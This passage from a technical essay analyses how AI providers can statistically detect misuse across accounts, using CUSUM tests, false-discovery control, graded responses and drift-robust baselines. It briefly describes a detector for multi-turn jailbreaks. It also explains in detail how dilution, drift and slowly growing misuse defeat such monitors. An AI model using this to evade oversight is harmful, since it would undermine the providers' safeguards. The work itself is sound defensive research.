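The figures in the table are for one test per account. A provider that tests every account weekly runs 52 tests on each in a year, or 780 if it tries every combination of three lengths of history and five misuse classifiers each week. With a false-positive rate of one in a million per test, a billion accounts could produce up to 780,000 false alarms a year instead of 1,000. The real number would be lower, because tests on overlapping data tend to give false positives on the same accounts.

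The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. Each of the 780 tests gets a rate of about 1.3 in a billion, and the fixed-sample formula then gives about 408 requests, 44% more than the 284 needed for a single test.

The same problem arises within a single text. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studies detectors that check a model's answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one) for the point where made-up content begins. An answer has about 120 tokens, and each could set off a false alarm. To wrongly flag only 1% of sound answers, a detector can raise at most about one false alarm per 10,000 tokens.

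Groups of accounts are harder to count because a provider can form them in many ways. If it groups the ten accounts with the highest totals out of 1,000 innocent ones, their combined total will be more than eight standard deviations above the average for ten accounts picked in advance. A provider should therefore form groups from payments, timing or content, without using the scores. If it does use the scores, it has to run the whole search on ordinary traffic to learn how high the best group scores by chance.

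A provider may also care less about the number of false alarms than about their share of all alarms. Statisticians call the expected share the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the p-values of all M tests and finding the largest *i* for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ i·q/M,

where *q* is the share of false alarms the provider will accept. It then flags the *i* accounts with the smallest p-values. With a billion accounts and a *q* of 10%, the procedure would flag about 10,000 accounts in the example, at a cut-off of 10,000 × 0.1/10⁹, or one in a million. If there were less misuse, the cut-off would become stricter automatically. A provider that instead wanted a 95% chance of no false alarms at all would need about 468 requests per misuser.

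### Testing after every request

A weekly test can leave misuse undetected for days. A sequential test updates the evidence after every request and stops once the evidence is strong enough. A threshold meant for a single test does not work here, because each extra check can produce another false alarm. If a test for unusually high or low totals has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once, running it at ten evenly spaced points as the data grow raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%.

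Adding up log-likelihood ratios solves this problem. For an ordinary account, the chance that the likelihood ratio *ever* exceeds a million is at most one in a million, however many requests the account sends. The threshold for the total is therefore the natural logarithm of a million, 13.8. In the worked example, each harmful request adds an average of d′²/2, or 0.064, so a misuser reaches the threshold after about 215 requests. That is fewer than 284 because the test can stop early when the evidence happens to be strong.

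This works only if the misuse starts with the account's first request. Each ordinary request lowers the total by 0.064 on average, so after 1,000 of them the total is around −64. A thief who then took over the account would send about 1,000 harmful requests before the total even returned to zero.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It has four steps:

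1. Score the new request. Let *x* be its score in standard deviations above the ordinary average.
2. Subtract a baseline of d′/2, halfway between the ordinary and harmful averages, and multiply the result by d′. This gives the log-likelihood ratio.
3. Add it to the running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds the threshold *b*.

In symbols,

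Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + d′·xₙ − d′²/2).

With a d′ of 0.358, five requests might go like this:

| Score *x* | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.11 | 0.11 |
| −1.2 | −0.49 | 0 (reset) |
| 1.4 | +0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | +0.26 | 0.70 |
| −0.3 | −0.17 | 0.52 |

The reset stops an account from building up credit through ordinary use. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) contrast Page's method with Walter Shewhart's earlier rule from factory quality control, which raises an alarm when the latest measurement alone is out of bounds. Shewhart's rule resembles a per-request filter and can be very slow to find small changes.

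The false alarm rate depends heavily on the baseline. If the provider subtracted only the ordinary average, ordinary requests would no longer pull the total down, and it would wander upward by chance. With a threshold of 18.4, an ordinary account would set off a false alarm roughly once every 2,700 requests, instead of less than once every 100 million requests.

A baseline can also be too high. A baseline halfway between the two averages is right if every request from a misuser carries evidence. If fewer than half do, for example because a stolen account's owner is still using it, the total tends to fall even during the misuse. The provider can run additional CUSUMs with lower baselines for such cases, though detection will still take longer than if every request carried evidence. Running three CUSUMs instead of one adds only about 17 requests to the delay if each is allowed a third of the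 permitted false alarms.

### How long detection takes

For a CUSUM, the usual measure of false alarms is the average number of ordinary requests before one occurs, written γ. Halme and Koivunen give a simple rule: a threshold of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ. The total has to climb to that threshold, so

average delay ≈ ln γ / (average evidence per harmful request) = ln γ / (d′²/2).

When γ is large, no method with the same γ can do substantially better in the worst case. For one false alarm per 100 million requests, ln γ is 18.4, and dividing by 0.064 gives about 287 requests. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 36 requests.

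The CUSUM's average of 287 is close to the fixed-sample figure of 284 only because of the rates chosen. The fixed sample catches 90% of misusers if the provider knows when the misuse began. The CUSUM works without that information, but some misusers will take longer than the average to detect.

The rule for the threshold is also cautious. For bell-curve scores with this d′, a standard correction gives an actual average of about 2.4 billion requests between false alarms. A provider that needs an average of only 100 million could lower the threshold to about 15.3 and detect misuse in about 230 requests. In practice, the provider would find the threshold by simulation, ideally using real scores from ordinary requests.

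If a billion accounts each send ten requests a day, one false alarm per 100 million requests adds up to 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. Keeping them to 1,000 a year requires a γ of 3.65 billion and raises the average delay to about 343 requests.

These delays assume that the score is the true log-likelihood ratio. Itkin proves that any other score, except a rescaled version of that ratio, gives a longer delay. In his experiment, the detector's learned score used evidence at less than a quarter of the rate he estimated was available in the data. The guarantee on false alarms also holds only while ordinary scores keep the distribution the provider measured. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026), which uses a CUSUM to recognize ships' radio transmitters, measures how far this guarantee fails from one day to the next.

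### What each method forgets

A monitor also has to forget old evidence, or ordinary activity from years ago will weigh on every decision. The main methods differ in how they do it:

| Method | What it forgets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, such as a calendar week | Everything, at the end of each window | Splits misuse that crosses a boundary |
| Rolling window | Each request once it reaches a set age | Needs the right length, and stores every score in the window |
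| Decaying memory | A constant fraction of all past evidence with each request | Old ordinary requests still dilute new harmful ones |
| CUSUM | Everything before the last reset to zero | Loses evidence when ordinary requests separate bursts of misuse |

Suppose a misuser sends the 284 requests of the worked example, half before midnight on Sunday and half after. A calendar-week test then counts 142 in each week and, at a false-positive rate of one in a million, has about a 31% chance of catching each half. It has a 53% chance of catching at least one of them, compared with 90% if all 284 had fallen in the same week.

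A rolling window avoids the boundary, but testing it after every request adds more chances of a false alarm. Decaying memory replaces the window with a single running total. Before adding each new score, the monitor multiplies the old total by a factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.993, a request's weight halves about every 98 requests, and the total eventually works as well as a plain sum of 284 scores at separating misusers from ordinary users.

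A CUSUM also stores only one number per account, or about four gigabytes for a billion accounts. It suits misuse that starts at an unknown time and then continues, as on a stolen account. When misuse comes in short bursts weeks apart, a long window or slow decay may keep evidence that a CUSUM has already discarded by resetting to zero.

### Alarms within a conversation

Recent uses of these methods on language models are mostly limited to a single conversation or text. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a CUSUM to jailbreaks that try to talk a model out of its safety rules over several turns. Its detector reads the internal state of an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and gives each turn a risk score between 0 and 1. It converts the score to log-odds, subtracts the average for benign conversations and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero.

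When the total is high but still below the threshold, a small second model simulates how the conversation might continue. It generates eight continuations with an attacker's next moves and eight with an ordinary user's, each three turns long. If the risk rises much more in the attacker's continuations, the detector raises an alarm early.

On three benchmarks, alarms came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model would have complied, with false-positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. The benign conversations covered the same topics as the attacks, so the detector could not succeed by recognizing the topic alone. Removing the CUSUM raised the false-positive rate on the main benchmark from 7.9% to 13.8%, which Yan and colleagues take as evidence that the CUSUM suppresses false alarms. But the detector also caught more attacks without it (93.8% instead of 88.7%) and caught them earlier, so part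 of the difference may come from the CUSUM acting as a stricter threshold. Comparing the two versions at equal false-positive rates would settle the question.

The detector subtracts the benign average instead of a halfway point, so its total doesn't tend to fall in benign conversations. This does little harm in conversations of about five turns, but it would cause many false alarms on an account with thousands of requests. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) makes a similar choice in its main experiments, which run a CUSUM over the tokens of one prompt.

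Itkin measured how much the accumulation contributes. At an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens, a simple detector that evaluated each token separately took 30.8 tokens to detect a hallucination, counting only those it caught. A better classifier, also without accumulation, took 17.9. Adding a CUSUM to that classifier reduced the delay to 13.4, so the better classifier shortened the delay almost three times as much as the accumulation did. The fastest detector took 11.5 tokens but caught only 24% of the hallucinations.

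A correct alarm can also come at the wrong time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, count an alarm as timely only if it falls between an AI agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. Their best monitors separated harmful tasks divided into parts from benign tasks with an AUC of 0.95, but all 17 monitor configurations did poorly at raising the first alarm in that interval. The test allowed a false-positive rate of up to 10%, which would be far too high for a service with a billion accounts.

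Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that sequential alarms should become central tools for overseeing deployed models. Xie is mainly concerned with detecting changes in the system's own behaviour, such as how often it refuses or makes errors. This requires watching only a few streams of data for the whole service, which avoids most of the difficulty of watching a billion accounts.

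### Alarms across accounts

Evidence on alarms across accounts is much thinner. In simulated traffic with ten benign conversations for every harmful one, Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of benign conversations. With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of campaigns at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for a standard monitor at the same rate. One such stream had 272 harmful and 27,200 benign conversations, so about 400 benign conversations would have included a refusal.

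The result shows that combining evidence from different accounts can improve detection, but the false-positive rate per conversation is thousands of times higher than one in a million. The monitor does not use a CUSUM, so the test provides little evidence for or against the delay formula.

Other fields already run CUSUMs on individual people or accounts. Hospitals have used them to check whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients has risen. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) describes this surgical use and applies a separate CUSUM to each account in a rating network to detect fraud.

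With many CUSUMs running at once, a long average time between false alarms doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) show why in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*. Suppose no account is misusing the service, so every alarm is false. If the average time to a false alarm is finite, one will eventually occur. The worst-case false discovery rate is therefore 100%, however rare the alarms are.

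They propose dividing the tolerable error rate by the expected length of monitoring. A provider that accepts a false discovery rate of 10% over an expected 52 weeks would set the limit at about 0.2% per week. One of their methods adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to running totals, so that strong evidence against many accounts lowers the threshold for each. In their simulations where the times of change were fixed, this method detected more of the real changes, and detected them sooner, than CUSUMs whose thresholds rose over time.

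A large service will always have some misusers, so the worst case, in which every alarm is false, is unlikely for common kinds of misuse. It matters more for rare and severe kinds, which may have no real cases for months.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A provider has options between doing nothing and suspending an account. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the problem of when to act on a signal in network security, where acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting before responding. An AI provider can similarly begin with closer automated review, which an innocent user may never notice, and require more evidence for human review, limits on use and suspension.

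The threshold for each response should depend on the cost of a mistake. Acting is worthwhile when the odds that the account is a misuser's exceed the cost of acting on an innocent user, divided by the benefit of acting on a misuser. If one account in 100,000 belongs to a misuser, the threshold for the total log-likelihood ratio is

ln(relative cost) + ln(100,000).

The relative costs below are only illustrative. The other figures follow from them for a billion accounts, with the worked example's classifier and misuse that begins with an account's first request:

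| Response | Relative cost of a mistake | Threshold | Ordinary accounts that ever reach it | Misusers among accounts that reach it | Average harmful requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer automated review | 0.001 | 4.6 | up to 10 million | 0.1% | 72 |
| Human review | 0.1 | 9.2 | up to 100,000 | 9% | 143 |
| Temporary limits | 1 | 11.5 | up to 10,000 | 50% | 179 |
| Suspension | 10 | 13.8 | up to 1,000 | 91% | 215 |

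Severity lowers the thresholds and rarity raises them. If stopping one kind of misuse is 100 times as valuable, its thresholds fall by 4.6, or about 72 requests. If that misuse is also 100 times as rare, the two effects cancel.

Human review of the 110,000 accounts in the second row, at ten minutes each, would take about ten people a full year. Better automated review can reduce the number of accounts people need to check. If a first stage wrongly flags 1% of accounts, and a second wrongly confirms one in 10,000 of those, the combined rate is one in a million. This assumes that the two stages make independent errors, which they may not.

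Waiting for review can also allow irreversible harm. Pramod and colleagues give the example of stolen data, which nobody can take back. A temporary limit on the account can be a sensible first response in such cases, because the provider can lift it if reviewers clear the account.

Providers already use graded responses. According to SC Media, OpenAI may block an answer, send the request to a less capable model or escalate the case for enforcement, where automated and human reviewers consider severity and repeat behaviour. Anthropic can warn users, or suspend or terminate their accounts. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous half-year. Not all the bans were for harmful requests, as Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* also lists unsupported locations and breaches of the terms of service as reasons.

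Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in that half-year and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. Neither percentage is a false-positive rate in the sense used here, because calculating that would require the number of ordinary accounts the company examined. The 11% covers only people who appealed, and the 0.4% leaves out any innocent users who gave up or opened another account. To estimate how many of its bans were mistaken, a provider would have to review a random sample of them, including those that nobody appealed.

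## Allowing for user behaviour that changes

The thresholds worked out so far hold only while ordinary scores keep the average and spread that the provider measured, and while each score varies independently of the others. Radio engineers call noise stationary if its statistics stay the same over time. Thermal noise in a receiver nearly meets both conditions, but user behaviour is less regular because people have habits, work in bursts and react to the same events. If the noise level is uncertain, some signals are undetectable however much data the provider collects. Correlation between requests also limits how much a long history improves detection.

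### How traffic changes

The working day is the most visible pattern. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.7 million requests made over two weeks on a large platform for AI agents. On weekday nights, requests arrived at 17.6% of the daytime rate. Tasks that people started followed the working day, but software started 35.8% of all tasks, at a fairly even rate around the clock.

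The average score can change even if no user does anything new. Suppose tasks started by software score 0.2 standard deviations higher than tasks started by people, and make up 30% of the traffic by day and 70% at night. The service's average score rises by 0.08 standard deviations every night.

Usage also changes over months, in addition to the daily changes. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, studied 6.12 billion requests that a platform hosting thousands of models received between April 2025 and April 2026. Daily volume rose until late summer and autumn and then fell. The number of models in use each day grew from fewer than 100 to more than 400 before settling somewhat lower. Over the year, requests became longer and answers shorter. A provider that measured its baseline in one month would have had a different mix of models and requests a few months later.

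Nixon and colleagues also found that daily and weekly cycles persisted all year, which suggests using a separate baseline for each hour of the week. That may work for a whole service but not for a small part of it. In four sets of traffic data that *Prism* (2025) examines, the traffic to a single model at a given hour barely predicted its traffic at the same hour the next day. Combining the traffic to thousands of models smooths out such swings, but a monitor for a rare kind of misuse covers only a small part of the traffic.

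Requests also come in bursts. *ServeGen* (2025) measures this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between requests by their average, which gives 1 for random arrivals. The ratio was often above 1, indicating bursts, but one workload stayed free of bursts for a whole day, and others changed from hour to hour. *FineServe* (2026) reports that burstiness differs with the size and design of the model. School terms, holidays and news also cause changes that a daily cycle doesn't capture. For example, many innocent people may ask how cyberattacks work after one is widely reported.

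Agents are replacing some of the requests that people used to type, and their traffic looks different. *TraceLab* (2026) describes coding agents that call a model again after each tool they use, include a long record of earlier work in every request, and then pause while a person reads the result. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which covers a day of traffic from three agent products, found that the agent software generated text and extra requests by itself, and that different sessions made identical tool requests. An update to popular agent software could therefore change the scores of many unrelated accounts on the same day.

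All these studies were done to help engineers run servers efficiently, so they deal with timing, length and volume. They give good reason to expect that a misuse classifier's scores also drift, but a provider has to measure the size of that drift on its own traffic.

### The SNR wall

Radio engineers have worked out what an uncertain noise level does to an energy detector, which measures only total power. Suppose the noise power is nominally σ², but the engineer knows only that it lies somewhere between σ²/r and r·σ². With no signal present, the average power can be as high as r·σ². With a signal of power P, it can be as low as σ²/r + P. If

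σ²/r + P ≤ r·σ²,

a quiet period with a signal can look the same as a noisy period without one, or even quieter. Dividing by σ² gives the weakest signal-to-noise ratio that the detector can handle:

r − 1/r.

Rahul Tandra and Anant Sahai, who analysed this limit in 2008, named it the SNR wall. If the noise level is uncertain by 1 dB either way, r is 1.26 and the wall is at 0.465, or about −3.3 dB. With an uncertainty of 0.1 dB, the wall is still at about −13.4 dB. To detect a signal at −20 dB, the engineer must know the noise level to within about 0.02 dB, or half a percent.

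The number of samples grows without limit as the signal approaches the wall. With S for the signal-to-noise ratio and z for the distance between the two quantiles, as before,

N = 2·z² / [S − (r − 1/r)]².

With a signal at −20 dB, for example, uncertainty that puts the wall at half the signal's strength raises the number required fourfold, from 260,000 to about a million, and the number becomes infinite if the wall reaches the signal's strength.

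Zeng and Liang (2009), in *Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio*, tested this in a simulation with four receivers and a signal at −20 dB. As they raised the number of samples from 40,000 to 180,000, the detection rate rose steadily if the detector had the exact noise level but hardly changed if the noise level was uncertain. They had set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, but with an uncertainty of 0.5 to 2 dB the actual rate was close to 50%, because the true noise was above the assumed level about half the time. With so many samples, the detector measured that small excess precisely and raised an alarm. They report that an uncertainty of 1 to 2 dB is normal for receiving equipment alone.

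Satellite navigation receivers have the same problem when unknown data bits force them to square partial sums. Jayaram and Murthy (2013) calculated in *Noncoherent Integration for Signal Detection* that an uncertainty of only 0.3 dB in the interference level would put a wall within 3 dB of what receivers could achieve at the time. The wall drops in proportion to the number of samples the receiver adds before squaring, so a receiver at the wall can detect weaker signals by lengthening each direct sum, but not by adding more squared sums.

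They also examined a method that multiplies each partial sum by the next one instead of squaring it. The noise in the two sums is independent, so its products average zero at any noise level, which removes the wall that comes from the noise level. However, a data bit can reverse the sign of a product, so the method fails when the bits are uncertain. Jayaram and Murthy proposed modified versions that tolerate uncertainty in both the noise level and the bits.

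### The same limit for scores

A radio receiver that has the code and knows the data bits largely avoids the wall. Multiplying by the code's plus and minus signs cancels a constant offset in the noise, so the sum averages zero when there is no signal. A provider that adds up misuse scores has no such signs, so any error in the average it assumes for ordinary use accumulates along with the evidence.

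Measure scores in standard deviations, and suppose that the ordinary average may drift by up to δ in either direction from the value the provider assumes. Let misuse raise a group's average score by Δ. An innocent group can then have an average as high as δ, and a misuser's group can have one as low as Δ − δ. If

Δ − δ ≤ δ, or Δ ≤ 2δ,

the two ranges overlap, and no number of requests can guarantee that the provider tells the groups apart. If Δ is larger than 2δ, the number of requests needed in the worst case is

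N = [z/(Δ − 2δ)]².

For the classifier with an AUC of 0.60, Δ is 0.358 if every request is harmful, and it shrinks in proportion as ordinary requests dilute the group. The target is again 90% detection at one false alarm in a million:

| Possible drift δ, in standard deviations | All requests harmful | Half harmful | One in ten harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 284 | about 1,140 | about 28,400 |
| 0.01 | about 318 | about 1,440 | about 145,000 |
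| 0.05 | about 546 | about 5,800 | out of reach |
| 0.10 | about 1,450 | out of reach | out of reach |
| 0.15 | about 10,700 | out of reach | out of reach |
| 0.18 | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach |

Dilution and drift make each other worse. A provider can make up for dilution by collecting more requests if the baseline is steady. But with a drift of 0.05, even a million requests aren't enough to detect an account where only one request in ten is harmful.

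A provider that ignores the drift gets more false alarms instead. If it keeps the threshold for 284 requests and the ordinary average rises by 0.1, the false-positive rate goes from one in a million to about one in 900. A billion innocent accounts would then produce about 1.1 million false alarms, up from 1,000.

Changes in the spread of the scores are less serious. If the standard deviation grows by 10%, the false-positive rate at the same threshold rises about eightfold. But the averages don't change, so the provider can still separate the groups by adding more requests.

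The limit of 2δ describes the worst case. If large drifts are rare, the provider will often detect a shift smaller than 2δ, but it can't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. The limit also applies only to drift that the provider fails to measure. A provider with millions of accounts can measure its overall average for the past hour very precisely and subtract it. The provider knows much less about the remaining drift, which is the difference between the overall average and the ordinary average for one group, such as security researchers or students in an exam week.

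### Requests from the same account

Even if the average score for the whole service never changed, each user would have their own average. A security researcher's questions, for example, might always look mildly suspicious. One user's scores are therefore correlated with each other.

If any two requests in an account have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total of N scores is N·[1 + (N − 1)·ρ] instead of N. The requests are worth only as much as

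N / [1 + (N − 1)·ρ]

independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. For the worked example:

| Correlation between requests | What 284 requests are worth | The most any number can be worth | Requests needed to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 284 | no limit | 284 |
| 0.001 | 221 | 1,000 | about 396 |
| 0.003 | 154 | 333 | about 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 74 | 100 | out of reach |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | out of reach |

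At a correlation of 0.01, even an unlimited history provides no more evidence than 100 independent requests. The worked example needs 284, so it never reaches its target. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, 284 correlated requests give about a 5% chance of detection, and an unlimited history would give about 12%.

A correlation of 0.01 between scores from the same user is easy to overlook, because ordinary users' personal averages then differ with a standard deviation of only 0.1, while single scores vary with a standard deviation of 1. A provider can detect it by averaging 284 scores from each of many innocent accounts. Those averages would have a standard deviation of 0.116 at a correlation of 0.01, compared with 0.059 if the scores were independent.

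Agent traffic can produce much stronger correlations. In the data that Zheng and colleagues analysed, the platform had already processed 98.1% of the input in the median request, because agents resend most of the same text each time. A classifier that reads the whole input would give successive requests nearly the same score. Scoring only the new text avoids counting the same evidence repeatedly, although the classifier may still need the earlier text to understand it.

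Correlation does less harm if it fades quickly. Suppose neighbouring requests have a correlation of 0.5, requests two apart 0.25, requests three apart 0.125, and so on. The provider then needs about three times as many requests as it would if they were uncorrelated, but the processing gain still grows without limit as requests are added.

Long-range dependence is an intermediate case, in which the correlation fades so slowly that its effects never become negligible. The hydrologist Harold Edwin Hurst found it in records of the Nile's floods, and engineers later found it in computer network traffic. His exponent, H, is 0.5 for independent data and approaches 1 as the dependence gets stronger. The d′ of a total grows as N^(1−H) instead of √N, so with an H of 0.8, doubling d′ takes 32 times as many requests instead of four times. Nixon and colleagues found that successive gaps between requests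 to the same model were often correlated. That is a reason to check scores for long-range dependence, though scores could behave differently from gaps.

### Comparing accounts with current traffic

The most direct way to correct for drift is to compare each account with similar accounts during the same period, much as Banaei and colleagues compared documents from the same source. If a news event raises everyone's scores by 0.1, the difference between an account and its comparison group does not change.

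The comparison depends on how well the group matches the account. If the group consists of general users and the account belongs to a security researcher, the difference includes everything that sets researchers apart. A narrower group matches better but may be small, so any misuse within it affects the baseline more. If 20% of the group's requests are harmful, the baseline rises by a fifth of the gap the provider is looking for. This reduces the gap from 0.358 to 0.29 and raises the number of requests needed from 284 to about 443.

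Radar operators have long set their thresholds from local noise. A radar divides its surroundings into cells by distance, and echoes from rain or waves can be much stronger in some cells than in others. For each cell it tests, the receiver measures the average power in the neighbouring cells and sets the threshold at a multiple of that average. Engineers call this constant false-alarm rate detection, or CFAR. If the noise is of the usual kind and its average power is known exactly, a false-alarm rate of one in a million requires a threshold of 13.8 times that average. If the receiver estimates the average from 32 neighbouring cells, the threshold must be 17.3 times the estimate, a loss of about 1 dB.

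The method has two well-known weaknesses, and a monitor that compares neighbouring accounts would share them. At a boundary, such as between land and sea, the neighbours on one side have a different noise level from the cell under test. Another target among the neighbours also raises the threshold. A target with 100 times the noise power in one of 32 cells makes the average about four times too high. Using the median of the neighbours instead of the average largely prevents this as long as targets occupy few of the cells.

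Zeng and Liang's own remedy estimates the noise from the same data that may contain the signal. They combine samples from several receivers and moments in a covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of samples varies together. The matrix's eigenvalues measure the strength of separate patterns in the data. Pure, independent noise is equally strong in every pattern, so the largest and smallest eigenvalues are nearly equal at any noise level. A signal that reaches several receivers strengthens only some patterns, which raises the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The detector uses this ratio, and in the simulation at −20 dB its detection rate rose with more samples.

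The ratio removes the uncertainty about the noise level but relies on the noise being independent. Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016), in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing*, prove that the method also has a wall when the noise is correlated by an unknown amount. If two noise samples have a correlation of ρ, the ratio is at least (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) even without a signal, which is 1.22 for a correlation of 0.1. Their example of correlated noise is interference from electrical machinery that reaches several receivers at once.

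A monitor could likewise look for accounts whose scores rise and fall together, which requires no exact baseline. It would face the same difficulty, because students with a common deadline also act together, and the provider doesn't know in advance how strongly their scores will be correlated.

### Comparing an account with its own past

A provider can remove a user's personal average by comparing the user's recent requests with their earlier ones. The security researcher's slightly raised scores are then part of the baseline. This removes the permanent correlation that limited the worked example to 100 requests. It also works well for stolen accounts, where the thief's requests follow a long record of the owner's.

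The baseline is itself an estimate and adds its own noise. If it comes from M earlier requests and the provider adds up N recent ones, the d′ of the comparison is

d′ / √(1/N + 1/M).

With 1,000 earlier requests, the worked example needs about 396 recent ones instead of 284. With 567 earlier requests, it needs 567 recent ones. With 283 or fewer, no number of recent requests is enough, because the baseline alone is too uncertain.

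Many accounts have too short a record to compare with their own past. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, half of all sessions had no more than two requests, while the largest 5% of sessions produced 56.1% of the traffic. Nixon and colleagues also found that most users sent relatively few requests. If someone opened an account for misuse, its baseline would already contain the misuse. A user who changes jobs or starts using an agent can also look like someone who has stolen the account. The provider can reduce these false alarms by combining the two comparisons and checking whether an account has changed more than similar accounts did over the same period.

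### Recalibrating the threshold

A provider can also remeasure ordinary scores periodically and adjust the threshold. The October 2026 study of ships' radio transmitters, *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, measured how quickly an old threshold fails and how well a new one works. Ships broadcast their identity in short bursts that anyone can forge, but each transmitter's hardware distorts the signal slightly. The researchers recorded these distortions for known ships in the Istanbul Strait, then used a CUSUM to detect transmitters not on their list.

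On recordings from the first session, the researchers chose a threshold at which 5% of runs of 50 bursts from known ships would set off a false alarm. At least ten days later, the same threshold gave false alarms on 20.9% of runs. The known ships' scores had shifted, but the detector could still tell them from unknown ships about as well as before. When the same trained models were tested on both periods, the AUC fell only from 0.967 to 0.956, a difference that could be chance.

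The theoretical guarantee failed by much more. At one threshold, the guaranteed average was at least 21,000 bursts between false alarms, but the measured average was about 108. At a higher threshold, the guaranteed average was more than 10¹⁴ bursts, and the measured average was about 433. The guarantee assumes that the scores are independent and that their distribution doesn't change, and neither assumption held.

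The study traces much of the failure to the average change in the running total for each burst from a known ship. That average should have been −1.354. It was −1.352 when the researchers drew training and test bursts at random from the same session, but about −0.87 for bursts recorded at least half an hour after the training data and −0.74 after ten days or more, so most of the shift appeared almost at once. A random split hides the shift because 91% of the test bursts came within a minute of a training burst from the same ship. A provider that tests its monitor on randomly selected requests could miss a similar shift in user behaviour.

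This average shift is too small to explain the result at the higher threshold. If every ship had shifted by this amount, the formula would still predict several hundred thousand bursts between false alarms, so a few unusual ships or runs of similar bursts probably caused many of the false alarms.

The same calculation for the misuse monitor shows that a CUSUM is sensitive to small changes in ordinary behaviour. If the average ordinary score rises by 0.05 standard deviations, the guarantee of 100 million ordinary requests between false alarms falls to about 585,000. If it rises by 0.1, the guarantee falls to about 3,400. At a rise of 0.18, half of d′, ordinary requests no longer lower the total on average, and the limit of 2δ equals the whole gap between harmful and ordinary scores. A provider can therefore track the average change in the total per ordinary request as an early warning that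 its threshold is out of date.

To recalibrate, the researchers took the first quarter of the known ships' later traffic, less than five hours of it, and chose a new threshold that gave 5% false alarms. On the remaining traffic, the false-alarm rate was 5.3% and the detector caught 88.8% of the runs from unknown ships. The false-alarm rate varied from 3.0% to 9.2% with the training of the underlying model. When they used only the first tenth, the threshold was higher, and the detector had 2.2% false alarms but caught only 71.4% of the runs from unknown ships.

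Recalibration can be done without examples of attacks, but the traffic it uses must be free of them. The researchers identified the known ships by the identity each burst claimed. If an attacker had used one of those identities during recalibration, the researchers would have counted the attacker's bursts as genuine and set the threshold too high. Their data contained no such attack, so they could not measure how much this would weaken detection.

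The danger is greater for an AI provider, which can't be sure that any large sample of traffic is free of misuse. If misuse grows slowly and the provider keeps recalibrating on recent traffic, each new baseline includes a little more of it. The monitor's false-alarm rate still looks normal, but its ability to detect that misuse declines. The same happens with a baseline for one account, where long-running misuse gets counted as the user's normal behaviour.

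The ship researchers suggest calibrating on traffic verified by other means, such as ships a port authority has identified, or repeating the calibration and comparing the thresholds. A provider could use accounts that staff have reviewed, though these may not be typical. It could also keep an old baseline alongside the current one and have staff investigate when the two diverge, since either misuse or an honest change in behaviour could be the cause. Running the classifier again on a fixed set of stored requests can rule out a change in the classifier itself.

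### Checking for a wall in advance

A provider can estimate its wall before it builds anything. Porr and Muñoz Bohollo (2022), in *BCI-Walls*, did this for brain-computer interfaces, which let people control a device through electrical signals from the scalp. Muscles and eye movements produce much stronger signals that change from moment to moment. Their test has three steps:

1. Find the highest and lowest noise power in a recording. The square root of their ratio is r, and r − 1/r is the wall.
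2. Estimate the signal-to-noise ratio of the brain signal that the person can control.
3. Compare the two. If the signal-to-noise ratio is below the wall, the interface can't work reliably.

In one recording of a person clenching their jaw, the highest noise power was about 174 times the lowest. This gave an r of 13.2 and a wall of about 11 dB. The signal was at about −9 dB. Keeping only frequencies between 8 and 12 Hz, where muscles produce less noise, lowered the wall to 5 dB and raised the signal to 7 dB. Across the participants, all eight activities passed the test with this narrow filter and none passed with minimal filtering. These results are predictions from measured signal and noise levels, not trials of a working interface.

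This test takes its noise power from two-second windows, so it is probably too strict for a detector that averages over several minutes. Brief bursts of noise partly even out over a longer period, so the long-run level is less uncertain than it would seem from the extremes in those windows. A provider should therefore measure drift over the same length of time as it adds up scores.

For example, the provider could compute the average score of several groups of innocent accounts in each month of a year and subtract the variation expected from chance. If the remaining variation spanned 0.12 standard deviations, δ would be 0.06. The classifier with an AUC of 0.60 could not reliably detect accounts in which fewer than about a third of the requests were harmful. To detect smaller fractions, the provider would need a better-matched comparison group or a score that, like the narrow filter, responds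 less to whatever makes ordinary users vary.

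## How much misuse can stay hidden as traffic grows

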